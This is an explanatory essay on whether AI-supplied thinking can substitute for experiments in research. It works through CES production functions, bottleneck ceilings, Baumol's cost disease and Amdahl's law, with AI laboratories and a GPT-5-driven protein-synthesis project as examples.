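# Thinking and Experiment as Complements in Research

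## Thinking and experiment as inputs to research

Research requires two kinds of input, thinking and experiment. Thinking is the mental work of forming ideas, designing experiments, writing code and interpreting results, whether done by people or AI systems. Economists call it cognitive labor. Experiment input is everything else research needs, such as equipment, materials, laboratory space, test subjects or the computing that runs trials.

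Economists have long studied how far one input can substitute for another, usually with workers and machines as the inputs. The question now also applies to research, because AI systems do some of the thinking and may come to do much more of it at low cost. Discovery could speed up enormously if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Otherwise, the supply of experiments limits how fast it can go.

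### Sorting the costs of one project

In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory in Boston, reported a joint project to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the procedure in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, designed plates of 78 recipes with four copies of each. Robots mixed the ingredients, incubated them for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein they produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. Six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 recipes on 480 plates. (OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), gives higher counts of more than 36,000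 recipes on 580 plates.) The best recipe cost 422 dollars per gram of protein, compared with 698 for the best one previously published.

Most of the project's inputs are easy to classify as thinking or experiment. The recipes, GPT-5's written interpretations of the data and the code that turned its designs into robot instructions are thinking. The robots, incubators, plate readers, chemicals, cell extract and DNA are experiment. The 422 dollars cover only the ingredients of the reaction. That figure measures what the project achieved, not what it spent on staff, machines and computing.

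Skilled manual work is harder to classify as thinking or experiment. Ginkgo's staff prepared the reagents, loaded them onto the machines and tested by hand whether stock solutions formed solid particles. In the first round, yields from copies of the same recipe varied by more than 40 percent on some plates. The team diluted some stocks and changed others, which reduced the typical variation to 17 percent. Diagnosing that problem is thinking, but carrying out the fix at the bench is partly manual skill, and OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory work still has practical details that require experienced operators. An AI system without hands cannot supply that skill, so the manual part of a technician's work should count as experiment input when we ask what abundant AI thinking would do. Wage bills therefore overstate how much a laboratory spends on thinking, because they count all of a technician's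 work as labor.

Simulations are hard to classify for a different reason. If the team had first simulated its reactions on a computer, writing the simulation would have counted as thinking and running it as experiment. But the chips that run GPT-5 supply thinking, so the same chip can count as either input, depending on what it is used for. Where exactly to draw the line is a convention, and a calculation that changes the convention partway through will give wrong results.

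### The production function and the elasticity of substitution

A research production function has the general form Y = F(T, E), where Y is research output per year, T is the amount of thinking and E is the amount of experiment input. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles Y, but the interesting case is when only T doubles.

The effect of a price change on the budget split depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is the percentage change in the cost-minimizing ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose thinking becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to experiments. If σ is 0.5, a cost-minimizing laboratory raises its ratio of thinking to experiments by about 5 percent, which is too little to offset the lower price, so thinking's share of the budget falls. If σ is 2, the ratio rises by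 about 20 percent and thinking's share grows. If σ is 1, the shares do not change.

Nothing guarantees that σ is the same number at every mix of inputs. The usual formula assumes that it is, hence its name, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function:

$$Y = \left(a\,T^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *a* is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula breaks down at σ = 1 exactly, where the exponent involves a division by zero, but as σ approaches 1 it turns into a simpler expression that economists call the Cobb-Douglas function:

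$$Y = T^{a}E^{1-a}$$

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies these two formulas to AI laboratories, with research computing as the experiment input.

Many papers write the exponent (σ − 1)/σ as ρ (rho). *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) does so in a model of the tasks that make up a job. Solving for σ gives σ = 1/(1 − ρ). A reader who confuses the two will make serious errors, since ρ = 0 means σ = 1, and ρ = 0.5 means σ = 2.

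Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, and inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes. OpenAI describes autonomous laboratories as complementary to AI models in the broader, everyday sense that each makes the other more useful. In the CES function, more experiment input raises the value of an extra hour of thinking unless σ is infinite, so even substitutes can be complementary in this sense. The technical distinction depends on how fast thinking loses value as it becomes plentiful. When the ratio of thinking to experiments rises by one percent, the value of an extra unit of thinking relative to an extra unit of experiment falls by 1/σ percent, which is more than one percent for complements.

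### What doubling the thinking does

To see the size of the effect, suppose we measure both inputs in units that make today's amounts equal 1, and the laboratory spends half its budget on each, which makes *a* one half. Output today is then also 1. Now suppose the thinking input doubles and the experiment input stays the same.

| σ | ρ | Case | Output after doubling thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | Fixed proportions | 1 |
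| 0.5 | −1 | Complements | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb-Douglas | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Substitutes | 1.46 |
| infinite | 1 | Perfect substitutes | 1.5 |

At σ = 0, the Leontief case, each unit of thinking needs a unit of experiment, so with 2 units of thinking and 1 of experiment, the extra thinking adds nothing and output is 1. If the two are perfect substitutes, output is their equally weighted sum, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. In the Cobb-Douglas case, output is √2, or about 1.41.

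When thinking doubles, the results for σ = 0.5 and σ = 2 differ by less than a tenth, which nobody would notice in a real laboratory. When it increases 100-fold, the same three formulas give 1.98, 10 and about 30. The value of σ therefore hardly matters for a modest change in staffing but largely determines the result of a very large one.

The way research works offers arguments for σ both above and below 1. For AI research, Whitfill and Wu argue on one side that better thinking can improve the design and selection of experiments, so that fewer are needed, and on the other that ideas eventually need testing, which uses a great deal of computing. The protein project provides some evidence for both. Thinking replaced a search at the bench when GPT-5 picked out several ingredients that later proved useful, including ribose and potassium phosphate, before anyone had shown it the paper in which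 other researchers reported the value of such ingredients. GPT-5 also proposed a number of enzymes that might have cut costs further, but most of those suggestions went unused because no supplier sold the enzymes.

However, the project cannot be used to estimate σ, because the effects of thinking and experiment cannot be separated. Before the marked improvement in the fourth round, the team had improved the thinking by giving GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the earlier paper, and had also improved the experiment input with a better DNA template and cell extract.

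Cobb-Douglas is the common default in models of research, partly because it is easy to work with. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses it to model new knowledge in AI as the product of computing and researchers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also uses it as the baseline for scientists and computing, then checks that choice against a general CES function. The check is useful because Cobb-Douglas assumes fairly easy substitution, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments.

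The value of σ can also depend on the size of the unit studied. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a model of automation in general, shows that, under additional assumptions, firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can together form an economy with a CES function and a σ between 0 and 1, even though no single firm substitutes one input for another. A laboratory with a rigid protocol is therefore weak evidence that its whole field is equally rigid.

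### Why a cost share measures a marginal effect

The example set *a* to one half because the budget split was even. This step relies on a general result, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives for AI research. If the last dollar a laboratory spent on thinking added more output than the last dollar it spent on experiments, it would gain by moving money from experiments to thinking until the difference disappeared. At the best mix, an extra dollar therefore adds the same output whether it is spent on thinking or on experiments.

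Now suppose the budget is 10 million dollars and 6 million of it pays for thinking. One percent more thinking costs 60,000 dollars, or 0.6 percent of the budget. With constant returns, 0.6 percent more money spread over everything buys 0.6 percent more output, and since a dollar does equally well anywhere, the same money spent on thinking alone does too. So one percent more thinking raises output by 0.6 percent, which is thinking's share of the budget. In symbols, with *p* for the prices of the two inputs:

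$$\frac{p_T T}{p_T T + p_E E} = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial T}\cdot\frac{T}{Y}$$

The left side is the cost share, the fraction of research spending that goes to one input. The right side is the elasticity of output with respect to thinking, the percentage gain in output from one percent more thinking. This elasticity is not the same as σ, despite the similar name.

The result assumes that spending is chosen well, which is often not true of research budgets. A university group whose grant pays for a microscope but forbids hiring cannot move money to staff, even if it knows that it should. Cunningham and colleagues argue that a firm's cost shares are still informative when its choices are not fully optimal, because they reflect what the firm believes about the value of each input. This is reasonable for a company free to spend as it likes, but less convincing where a funding agency fixes the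 split.

A cost share also measures the effect of extra thinking only near the current mix of inputs, and σ determines how that effect changes as the mix changes. The complements, Cobb-Douglas and substitutes rows of the table all start from equal shares, so in each the first extra percent of thinking adds about 0.5 percent to output. Once thinking has doubled, a further percent adds 0.33 percent if σ is 0.5 and 0.59 percent if σ is 2.

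Cunningham and colleagues would rather measure the slope, or local response, directly than commit to a formula for the full function, such as CES. They think nobody has a good idea what that function looks like for AI research, since it depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI systems differ from human researchers. Their approach seems right for forecasting the next year or two, because a local measure is enough when the mix of inputs changes little.

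### Ideas get harder to find

The production function describes a field at one moment. Over time, discoveries become harder to make because research tends to use up the easier ones first. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) split growth into the number of researchers and the productivity of each. Across industries, products and firms, they found that the number of researchers was rising substantially while their productivity fell sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported from an earlier draft that research effort has to double every 13 years to hold growth constant, an increase of a little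 over 5 percent a year. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews their evidence alongside other papers and reaches a similar view, with the reservation that innovation only "mostly" gets harder.

Whitfill and Wu combine this effect with the production function in one equation. In the notation used above it reads:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(T,E)^{\lambda}$$

A is the level of technology (in their case, the quality of AI algorithms) and Ȧ is its improvement per year. θ is a scaling constant, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the waste when many people work in parallel. When φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find in proportional terms. For example, if φ = 0 and effort is constant, technology improves by the same absolute amount every year. If that amount is 10 units, growth is 10 percent when the level is 100 but only 5 percent when it reaches 200. The growth rate keeps falling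 unless F rises.

The exponent φ and the elasticity σ describe separate obstacles. A field can slow down because its easy discoveries have already been made, even when thinking and experiments are perfectly balanced, so a slowdown alone is no evidence that experiments are the scarce input.

### Physical and computational experiments

In a physical experiment, researchers work with matter, for example by mixing chemicals, growing cells, heating an alloy or treating a patient. A computational experiment runs on a computer, for example when an AI researcher trains a small model to test whether a new algorithm works. Simulations of physical systems are also computational experiments, but their results are only as good as the simulation's match to the real system.

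Most of the recent literature on thinking and experiment as research inputs deals with computational experiments in AI laboratories, mainly because of interest in a software intelligence explosion. This is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with computing hardware held fixed. Better AI would supply more thinking for AI research, which would produce still better AI. Whether this loop continues depends heavily on whether the fixed amount of computing hardware limits progress.

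Computing is also convenient to measure. Researchers can count it in arithmetic operations and look up what it costs to rent, which allowed Whitfill and Wu to assemble estimates of computing, staff and wages for four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Physical experiments have no common unit. An hour on an electron microscope, a litre of cell extract and a hundred volunteers for a drug trial can be added together only as money, and their prices change for unrelated reasons.

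Computing is also an unusual experimental input because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, its price falls rapidly while wages do not. Applying an elasticity estimated in AI laboratories to biology or materials science therefore requires a separate argument, since better chips do not shorten a 20-hour incubation.

<!-- Correction for the editor: the last sentence before the heading "Ideas get harder to find" contains a typing error. It should read: "For forecasting the next year or two this seems right, since a local measure is enough when the mix changes little." -->

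## The bottleneck argument, premise by premise

Better ideas cannot shorten a 20-hour incubation either. At best they reduce the number of incubations a project needs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which models the human effort remaining in AI-assisted work, argues that even if AI could design the perfect drug in seconds, the clinical trials would still take years. The paper adds that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, acknowledges such physical delays in "Machines of Loving Grace", his essay on what powerful AI could achieve.

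The bottleneck argument extends this reasoning from single projects to research as a whole:

1. Research needs both thinking and experiment input.
2. AI makes thinking abundant.
3. Experiment input grows slowly.
4. The elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1.
5. Therefore the speed of research, meaning its output per year, approaches a ceiling that depends on the supply of experiment input.

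Many versions add a further step:

6. Ideas get harder to find, so progress slows down even while research runs at the ceiling.

The first three premises do not produce a ceiling on their own. In the Cobb-Douglas case, where σ is 1, research needs both inputs and yields nothing without experiments. Yet with equal cost shares, a million times as much thinking still raises output a thousandfold, and more thinking raises it further. Anyone who argues that the need for experiments limits how much AI can speed up science is therefore relying on the premise about σ, whether or not they state it.

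The premise that thinking becomes abundant is usually assumed. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) supposes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that needs only a computer, and asks what would then limit progress. Its answer includes physical evidence, the selection of questions, validation, trust and accountable institutions. The two-input argument counts the selection of questions as thinking, and therefore as abundant, and leaves out trust and institutional authority. If research needs those too and they grow slowly, the true ceiling is lower than the two-input formula implies.

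### Deriving the ceiling

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ in the CES function is negative. A huge number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the term for thinking disappears as T grows without limit, and only the term for experiments remains:

$$\left(a\,T^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} \;\longrightarrow\; (1-a)^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\,E$$

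The ceiling is proportional to E. A laboratory that doubles its experiment input doubles its ceiling, and if experiment input grows by 3 percent a year, so does the ceiling. With today's inputs and output all set to 1, the weight 1 − a equals today's experiment cost share, *s*, and the ceiling is

$$Y_{\max} = s^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table gives this maximum speed of research as a multiple of today's speed.

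| Experiment cost share | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 215 | 1 billion |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.0 | 512 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Experiments' share of costs, *s*, matters as much as σ, though debates about the bottleneck concentrate on σ. The logarithm of the ceiling is σ/(1 − σ) times the logarithm of 1/*s*, so doubling either factor squares the ceiling. A field that spends nine tenths of its budget on experiments cannot triple its speed when σ is 0.9, which is close to Cobb-Douglas, while one that spends a tenth can speed up by up to tenfold when σ is 0.5.

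Research approaches the very high ceilings in the table extremely slowly, so they are not forecasts. With equal cost shares and a σ of 0.7, reaching half the ceiling takes about 12 times as much thinking. At a σ of 0.9, where the ceiling is 512, it takes about 7 billion times as much. A hundredfold increase in thinking at that σ raises output only 7.5 times, compared with 10 times in the Cobb-Douglas case, which has no ceiling.

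The share and the output in the formula also have to come from the same date. For example, if cost shares start equal, σ is 0.5 and thinking doubles, output rises from 1 to 1.33 and the experiment share rises to two thirds. The formula then gives a ceiling of 1.5 times the new output, which is 2, as before. Combining the new share with the old output would give a ceiling of 1.5, which is too low.

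### Slower progress under the ceiling

The ceiling applies to research output per year. When φ is below 1, technology grows more and more slowly unless that output rises. Once output reaches the ceiling, it can rise only as fast as experiment input.

In the earlier example, φ is 0 and a technology at level 100 improves by 10 units a year. If λ is 1 and abundant thinking raises research to its ceiling of five times the old speed, the technology improves by 50 units a year, which is initially 50 percent growth. After eight years it has reached 500, compared with 180 without the speedup, and 50 units a year is again only 10 percent growth. A ceiling on the speed of research therefore doesn't limit how far technology can advance. If experiment input grows steadily, technology's growth rate in this example settles at the growth rate of experiment input instead of falling toward zero.

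*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses how AI might progress beyond human-level ability to far greater ability, is more optimistic about this step. It argues that automated research could raise output far more than growing difficulty lowers it, and that it would be a strong assumption that even millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. But it limits the argument to the cognitive side of research, since artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data. Its optimism therefore depends on the premises in dispute.

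### Baumol's cost disease

The idea that slow inputs come to dominate predates the debate about AI. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth, including many services, grow. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It occurs when people cannot easily replace the slow industry's product with the fast one's. As food becomes cheaper, for example, people do not eat much more of it, so a growing share of their spending goes to services such as haircuts and schooling.

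The same thing happens inside a laboratory when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and the price of thinking falls to a hundredth of its original level, a cost-minimizing laboratory that had split its budget evenly between thinking and experiments will use ten times as much thinking per experiment. But thinking's share of the budget will drop from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Further improvements in thinking will then make little difference, because the laboratory spends little on it.

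In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) apply this idea to research. They divide the work of finding new ideas into many tasks, such as analyzing data, sequencing genomes and testing chemical reactions, with a σ below 1 between tasks. People perform each task until someone automates it, and then machines perform it. As machines become plentiful, output comes to depend on the tasks that people still perform. If φ is below 1, automating a single batch of tasks raises the level of technology but does not change its long-run growth rate.

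Automation has a larger effect when it continues, as in a version of the model where a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. A fixed number of researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which works like a growing research staff and can sustain growth. Full automation can produce infinite technology in finite time if φ is above 0. Aghion and colleagues treat this as a mathematical possibility and then list obstacles to it.

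One of these obstacles is close to the bottleneck argument. If a superintelligent AI raises productivity without limit in only some tasks, and σ is below 1, output then depends entirely on the other tasks. Computing speed has increased about a hundred-billion-fold since the Second World War, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits how much further they can improve. Aghion and colleagues describe the lasting constraint as "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In research, a cell culture that needs three weeks to grow fits that description.

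According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones (2025) finds that research steps that are hard to improve limit AI's effect on new ideas, and Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that a σ below 1 between tasks slows growth even when AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas. These later models both assume that tasks are complements, so their agreement is not independent evidence for that assumption.

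### Scarce tasks and scarce experiments

The task version and the two-input version look alike, but they have different ceilings. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the task ceiling for AI research. If L is the number of human researchers and AI can perform a fraction α of the tasks in unlimited amounts, the most research they can produce is

$$L\,(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

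At a σ of 0.5, automating half of the tasks allows research to go four times as fast, while an experiment cost share of one half allows only a doubling. The difference arises because the researchers who did the automated tasks can move to the other half, which doubles the staff on every remaining task. When AI takes over the thinking, it doesn't free any electron microscopes for experiments, because none were being used for thinking.

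The task ceiling also rises as AI learns to do more tasks. With σ still at 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times the original speed when people perform a tenth of the tasks, and 10,000 times when they perform a hundredth. In the two-input version, AI already does all the thinking, so only more or better experiments can raise the ceiling.

Results from task models therefore cannot settle whether experiments limit research. In Tadepalli's model, computing means the chips that run automated researchers, and he notes that the model cannot show whether a shortage of computing for experiments would prevent a software intelligence explosion. The model does show that making AI more efficient at tasks it can already do eventually runs into Baumol's effect, because the tasks that still need people limit overall progress.

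### Saturation in the whole economy

The two-input ceiling also appears in a model of the whole economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector includes anything that acts on the world, such as an arm or an excavator's shovel, and all work that people must do in person. Surgery therefore counts as physical, even though it takes a lot of thought. The intelligence sector covers work that people or AI can do remotely. Its role is to make good use of physical capabilities.

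They combine the two sectors in a CES function, with P for physical output and τ for its weight. When intelligence grows without limit and P stays fixed, total output approaches

$$\left(\tau P^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = \tau^{-\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}\,P$$

This is the research ceiling in different notation. Kording and Marinescu call the result intelligence saturation, meaning that once perfect intelligence has eliminated all waste in the use of physical capabilities, more intelligence adds nothing.

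Their baseline σ is 0.6. With a physical weight of one half, that would let output rise to about 2.8 times its starting level. They acknowledge that nobody has directly measured σ between the two sectors, so they borrow an estimate for capital and labor in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labor the intelligence input. The analogy is loose, since much factory labor is manual and would belong to their physical sector.

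Kording and Marinescu also collect evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. Computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point to annual economic growth, despite enormous gains in computing. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as earnings rise. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and American users surveyed in late 2024 reported saving 5.4 percent.

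All of this evidence is compatible with saturation, but none of it isolates σ. The chatbot figures reflect what early tools could do and how people used them when intelligence was still far from abundant. Kording and Marinescu also cite falling research productivity, which could equally come from easy ideas running out. The case for a ceiling in their model therefore depends mainly on the elasticity they borrowed.

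### The argument applied to AI research

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* applies the argument to AI laboratories, where experiments require computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, had estimated that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. It now considers that assumption probably wrong, because AI research also needs data from experiments. If effort and experiments are complements, software progress accelerates only until computing power runs short, and further acceleration requires the physical work of obtaining more chips.

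Epoch AI's evidence is indirect. Among the areas of software it has examined, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing for experiments and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, though Epoch AI accepts that it does not show how hard they are to replace. Epoch AI also points out that decades of better programming tools and laboratory equipment produced no explosion in research, but concedes that this does not directly test the relation between effort and experiments. That observation is also dated, since by 2026 Tadepalli could cite AI companies reporting that AI had sped up their internal research.

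Epoch AI knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it uses one from manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval (2014) put σ between labor and capital at 0.7. It claims that with this value a software explosion would "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold. It does not rule out a σ of 1 or more in AI research, but thinks an explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

Tom Davidson's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) rejects much of this reasoning but tries to reconstruct the calculation. It converts 0.7 to a ρ of about −0.4, assumes equal weights and finds that AI software could improve at most about 6 times as fast as today (5 without the rounding). Diminishing returns would then slow progress further. Davidson says he is not sure where "less than an order of magnitude" comes from.

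His puzzlement is understandable, because the ceiling of 5 or 6 limits how fast software improves in a year, while Epoch AI's claim is about how much it improves in total. Deriving the second from the first requires an assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find. When effort is the only input, a software explosion sustains itself if λ/(1 − φ) is above 1, so Epoch AI's earlier "about as likely as not" suggests a value near 1. At exactly 1, a fivefold speed-up wears off by the time efficiency has improved fivefold, as in the example of the technology that rose from 100 to 500. That would explain the claim, but Epoch AI doesn't give this derivation.

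Forethought also calculates the maximum speed for a range of published elasticities. A σ of 0.5 gives 2 times today's speed, 0.67 gives 4, 0.83 gives 32 and 0.87 gives about 100. The note keeps the experiment share at one half throughout and describes it as less important than σ. Fixing the share hides much of the uncertainty. At a σ of 0.7, lowering the share from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the maximum from 1.3 to 215 times today's speed, a wider range than Forethought gets from varying σ.

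### Objections to each premise

Hardly anyone denies that research needs experiments in practice, but Forethought offers a thought experiment to show that it doesn't need them in principle. An unlimited number of AI systems could work through a neural network's arithmetic by thinking, which would replace computing entirely. This works only because an experiment in AI research is itself a calculation. Researchers cannot work out an unknown property of a new material by thought alone unless existing theory already predicts it.

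Others doubt that thinking will become abundant soon. Epoch AI examined 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that only 6 require abstract reasoning alone. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether current models can move beyond existing concepts. If these doubts are right, the bottleneck would come later, but they do not refute the argument for it. Several of Epoch AI's tasks, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, are hands-on work that AI thinking cannot replace. Counting them as experiment input raises the experiment share and lowers the ceiling.

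One objection to the premise that experiment input grows slowly is that thinking can improve experiments. Aghion and colleagues describe a case where a superintelligent AI finds ways to make physical tasks ever more productive, which removes the ceiling unless natural laws limit those gains. Forethought notes that in AI laboratories, doubling algorithmic efficiency allows twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips.

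Most of the dispute is about σ. Whitfill and Wu regard it as "not at all obvious" that thinking and computing are complements in AI research. Forethought objects to borrowing σ from manufacturing, where the estimates cover small changes in the number of workers and no changes in their intelligence. It also argues that AI research has several possible routes, and that an explosion requires only one of them to work without much computing. On that view, the relevant elasticity is that of the most favorable route. The same could hold in physical science if a field can switch to problems that need few experiments, but a company that needs a clinical trial for a particular drug cannot switch.

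One can also accept a σ below 1 but deny that the ceiling matters yet. Forethought considers ceilings below 10 implausible for AI research and thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. It argues that within this range the exact value makes little difference until thinking has increased by a factor of around 100,000. But the value matters well before then. With equal weights, a thousand times as much thinking multiplies output by about 10 if σ is 0.83 and by about 32 if σ is 1, a threefold difference in the speed of research.

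The last step, that harder ideas slow progress, depends on why ideas get harder to find. One explanation is that researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new. Aghion and colleagues think this may not hold back an AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person. The other explanation is that earlier researchers made the easy discoveries, in which case AI systems, like people, have only the harder ones left to make.

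## Amdahl's law and Gustafson's law applied to science

People who make the bottleneck argument informally usually cite Amdahl's law and seldom mention an elasticity. The law, from computer engineering, describes how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it gets faster.

### Amdahl's law

In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967), the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl argued against the idea that the future lay in computers with many processors working in parallel. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions a computer executed were "housekeeping", meaning the management of data. This work seemed sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought a specialized machine might halve the housekeeping but would almost certainly not cut it to a third. If 20 of every 100 units of work cannot be shared, the machine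 can become at most five times as fast. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times.

His paper makes the argument in words. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the formula that engineers now use, where *s* is the share of time that goes to serial work, *p* is the rest and *N* is the number of processors:

$$\text{Speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + p/N}$$

However large *N* becomes, the speed-up stays below 1/*s*.

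To apply this to research, let experiments be the serial part and let *N* be the factor by which thinking gets faster. Suppose a project lasts 100 weeks, with 60 spent on experiments and 40 on thinking. If AI makes the thinking 10 times as fast, the project lasts 64 weeks, a speed-up of 1.56. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast, the project lasts 60.4 weeks, and with infinitely fast thinking it lasts 60, a speed-up of 1.67. The first tenfold improvement therefore saves 36 of the 40 weeks that faster thinking could ever save.

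Duraisamy (2025) does the same calculation for aviation in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 30 percent of what holds the industry back, which would limit the speed-up to about 1.4 times, even with perfect AI. He calls the analysis simplistic but rules out a tenfold speed-up.

### Amdahl's law as a CES function

The law looks like pure arithmetic, but it contains a specific elasticity of substitution. Let T and E now stand for the speeds of thinking and experiments relative to today, and let *a* be thinking's share of the elapsed time. The times of successive steps add up, and a laboratory that does one project after another completes

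$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{a}{T} + \dfrac{1-a}{E}} = \left(a\,T^{-1} + (1-a)\,E^{-1}\right)^{-1}$$

projects in the time that one takes today. This is the CES function with an exponent of −1. Setting (σ − 1)/σ equal to −1 gives σ = 0.5.

Although every project needs a fixed set of experiments, σ is above zero because faster thinking can substitute for faster experiments. If an experiment takes a week longer, the team can still finish on time by spending a week less on thinking, but it cannot skip the experiment.

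The weights in this version are shares of time, whereas the ceiling formula in the previous section used shares of cost. The two can differ widely. A cell culture that grows for three weeks in an incubator may cost little, but it has a large weight in Amdahl's law. Using cost shares in the law therefore gives the wrong elapsed time.

The speed of thinking is also different from its quantity. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at AI companies to imagine 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, and counted this as 900 times as much thinking. If the copies cannot divide a project's thinking among themselves, only the 30-fold speed shortens the project. The difference hardly matters in the 100-week example, because a factor of 30 already gives a speed-up of 1.63. The interviews suggested that computing for experiments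 would probably be the bottleneck at AI laboratories.

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, describes Amdahl's law as the case of perfect complements, with an elasticity of zero rather than the 0.5 above. His elasticity, ε, measures substitution between the outputs of two tasks when a worker can move time from one to the other. Suppose AI makes a tenth of someone's work five times as fast. With ε = 0, the worker spreads the saved time over both tasks and total output rises by 8.7 percent, as in Amdahl's formula. Rewriting Cunningham's formula in terms of speeds gives σ = 1/(2 − ε) for ε below 2, so ε = 0 and σ = 0.5 describe the same case.

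### Running several projects at once

Amdahl's formula assumes that the equipment sits idle while people think. A laboratory with several projects can avoid much of this idle time by starting one project before finishing another, which computer engineers call pipelining.

Suppose each 100-week project consists of 40 weeks of planning followed by 60 weeks on the laboratory's only bench. If the team plans the next project while the bench is busy, it finishes a project every 60 weeks instead of every 100. Output rises by a factor of 1.67 without any AI, though each project still takes 100 weeks. Infinitely fast thinking would then cut each project to 60 weeks, but output would not rise, because each project would still occupy the bench for 60 weeks.

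This is the case of fixed proportions with no waiting. If T and E now stand for the weeks of thinking and bench time available in a year, yearly output is

$$Y = \min\left(\frac{T}{40}, \frac{E}{60}\right)$$

and σ is 0. The pipelined laboratory has already collected the gain that Amdahl's law credits to faster thinking. For a busy facility, the law is therefore too optimistic about output. Particle accelerators with finite beam time and telescopes with limited observing schedules, two of the examples in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, may be close to this case.

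Amdahl considered a similar case, in which a separate processor did the housekeeping. His limit still applied, and he calculated that there would be no use in making the main processor more than three to four times as fast as the housekeeping one, whereas under Amdahl's law more speed always helps a little.

The same people and equipment can thus have a σ of 0.5 or 0, depending on how the laboratory schedules its work.

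Whether output or elapsed time matters more depends on how far discoveries build on one another. Researchers at ten benches can answer ten independent questions at once. But if five 100-week projects each need the result of the one before, the chain takes 500 weeks however many benches there are, and infinitely fast thinking would shorten it to 300. Computer engineers distinguish between the two measures. The Gordon Bell Award, which Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988) won for the work in *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, recognizes contributions to either speed-up or throughput.

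Running many projects at once also takes coordination. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes another fixed-proportions model, in which useful research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means to divide, coordinate and integrate their work. The paper suggests that raw inputs have usually been scarcer, but that could change if AI multiplies them quickly.

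Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) cites Amdahl's law for two kinds of limit. Inside the company, its AI model Claude produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. More reviewers or automated review can shorten that queue. In the wider world, Anthropic notes, more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Those decades have to pass no matter how much work is done in parallel.

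### What the law takes for granted

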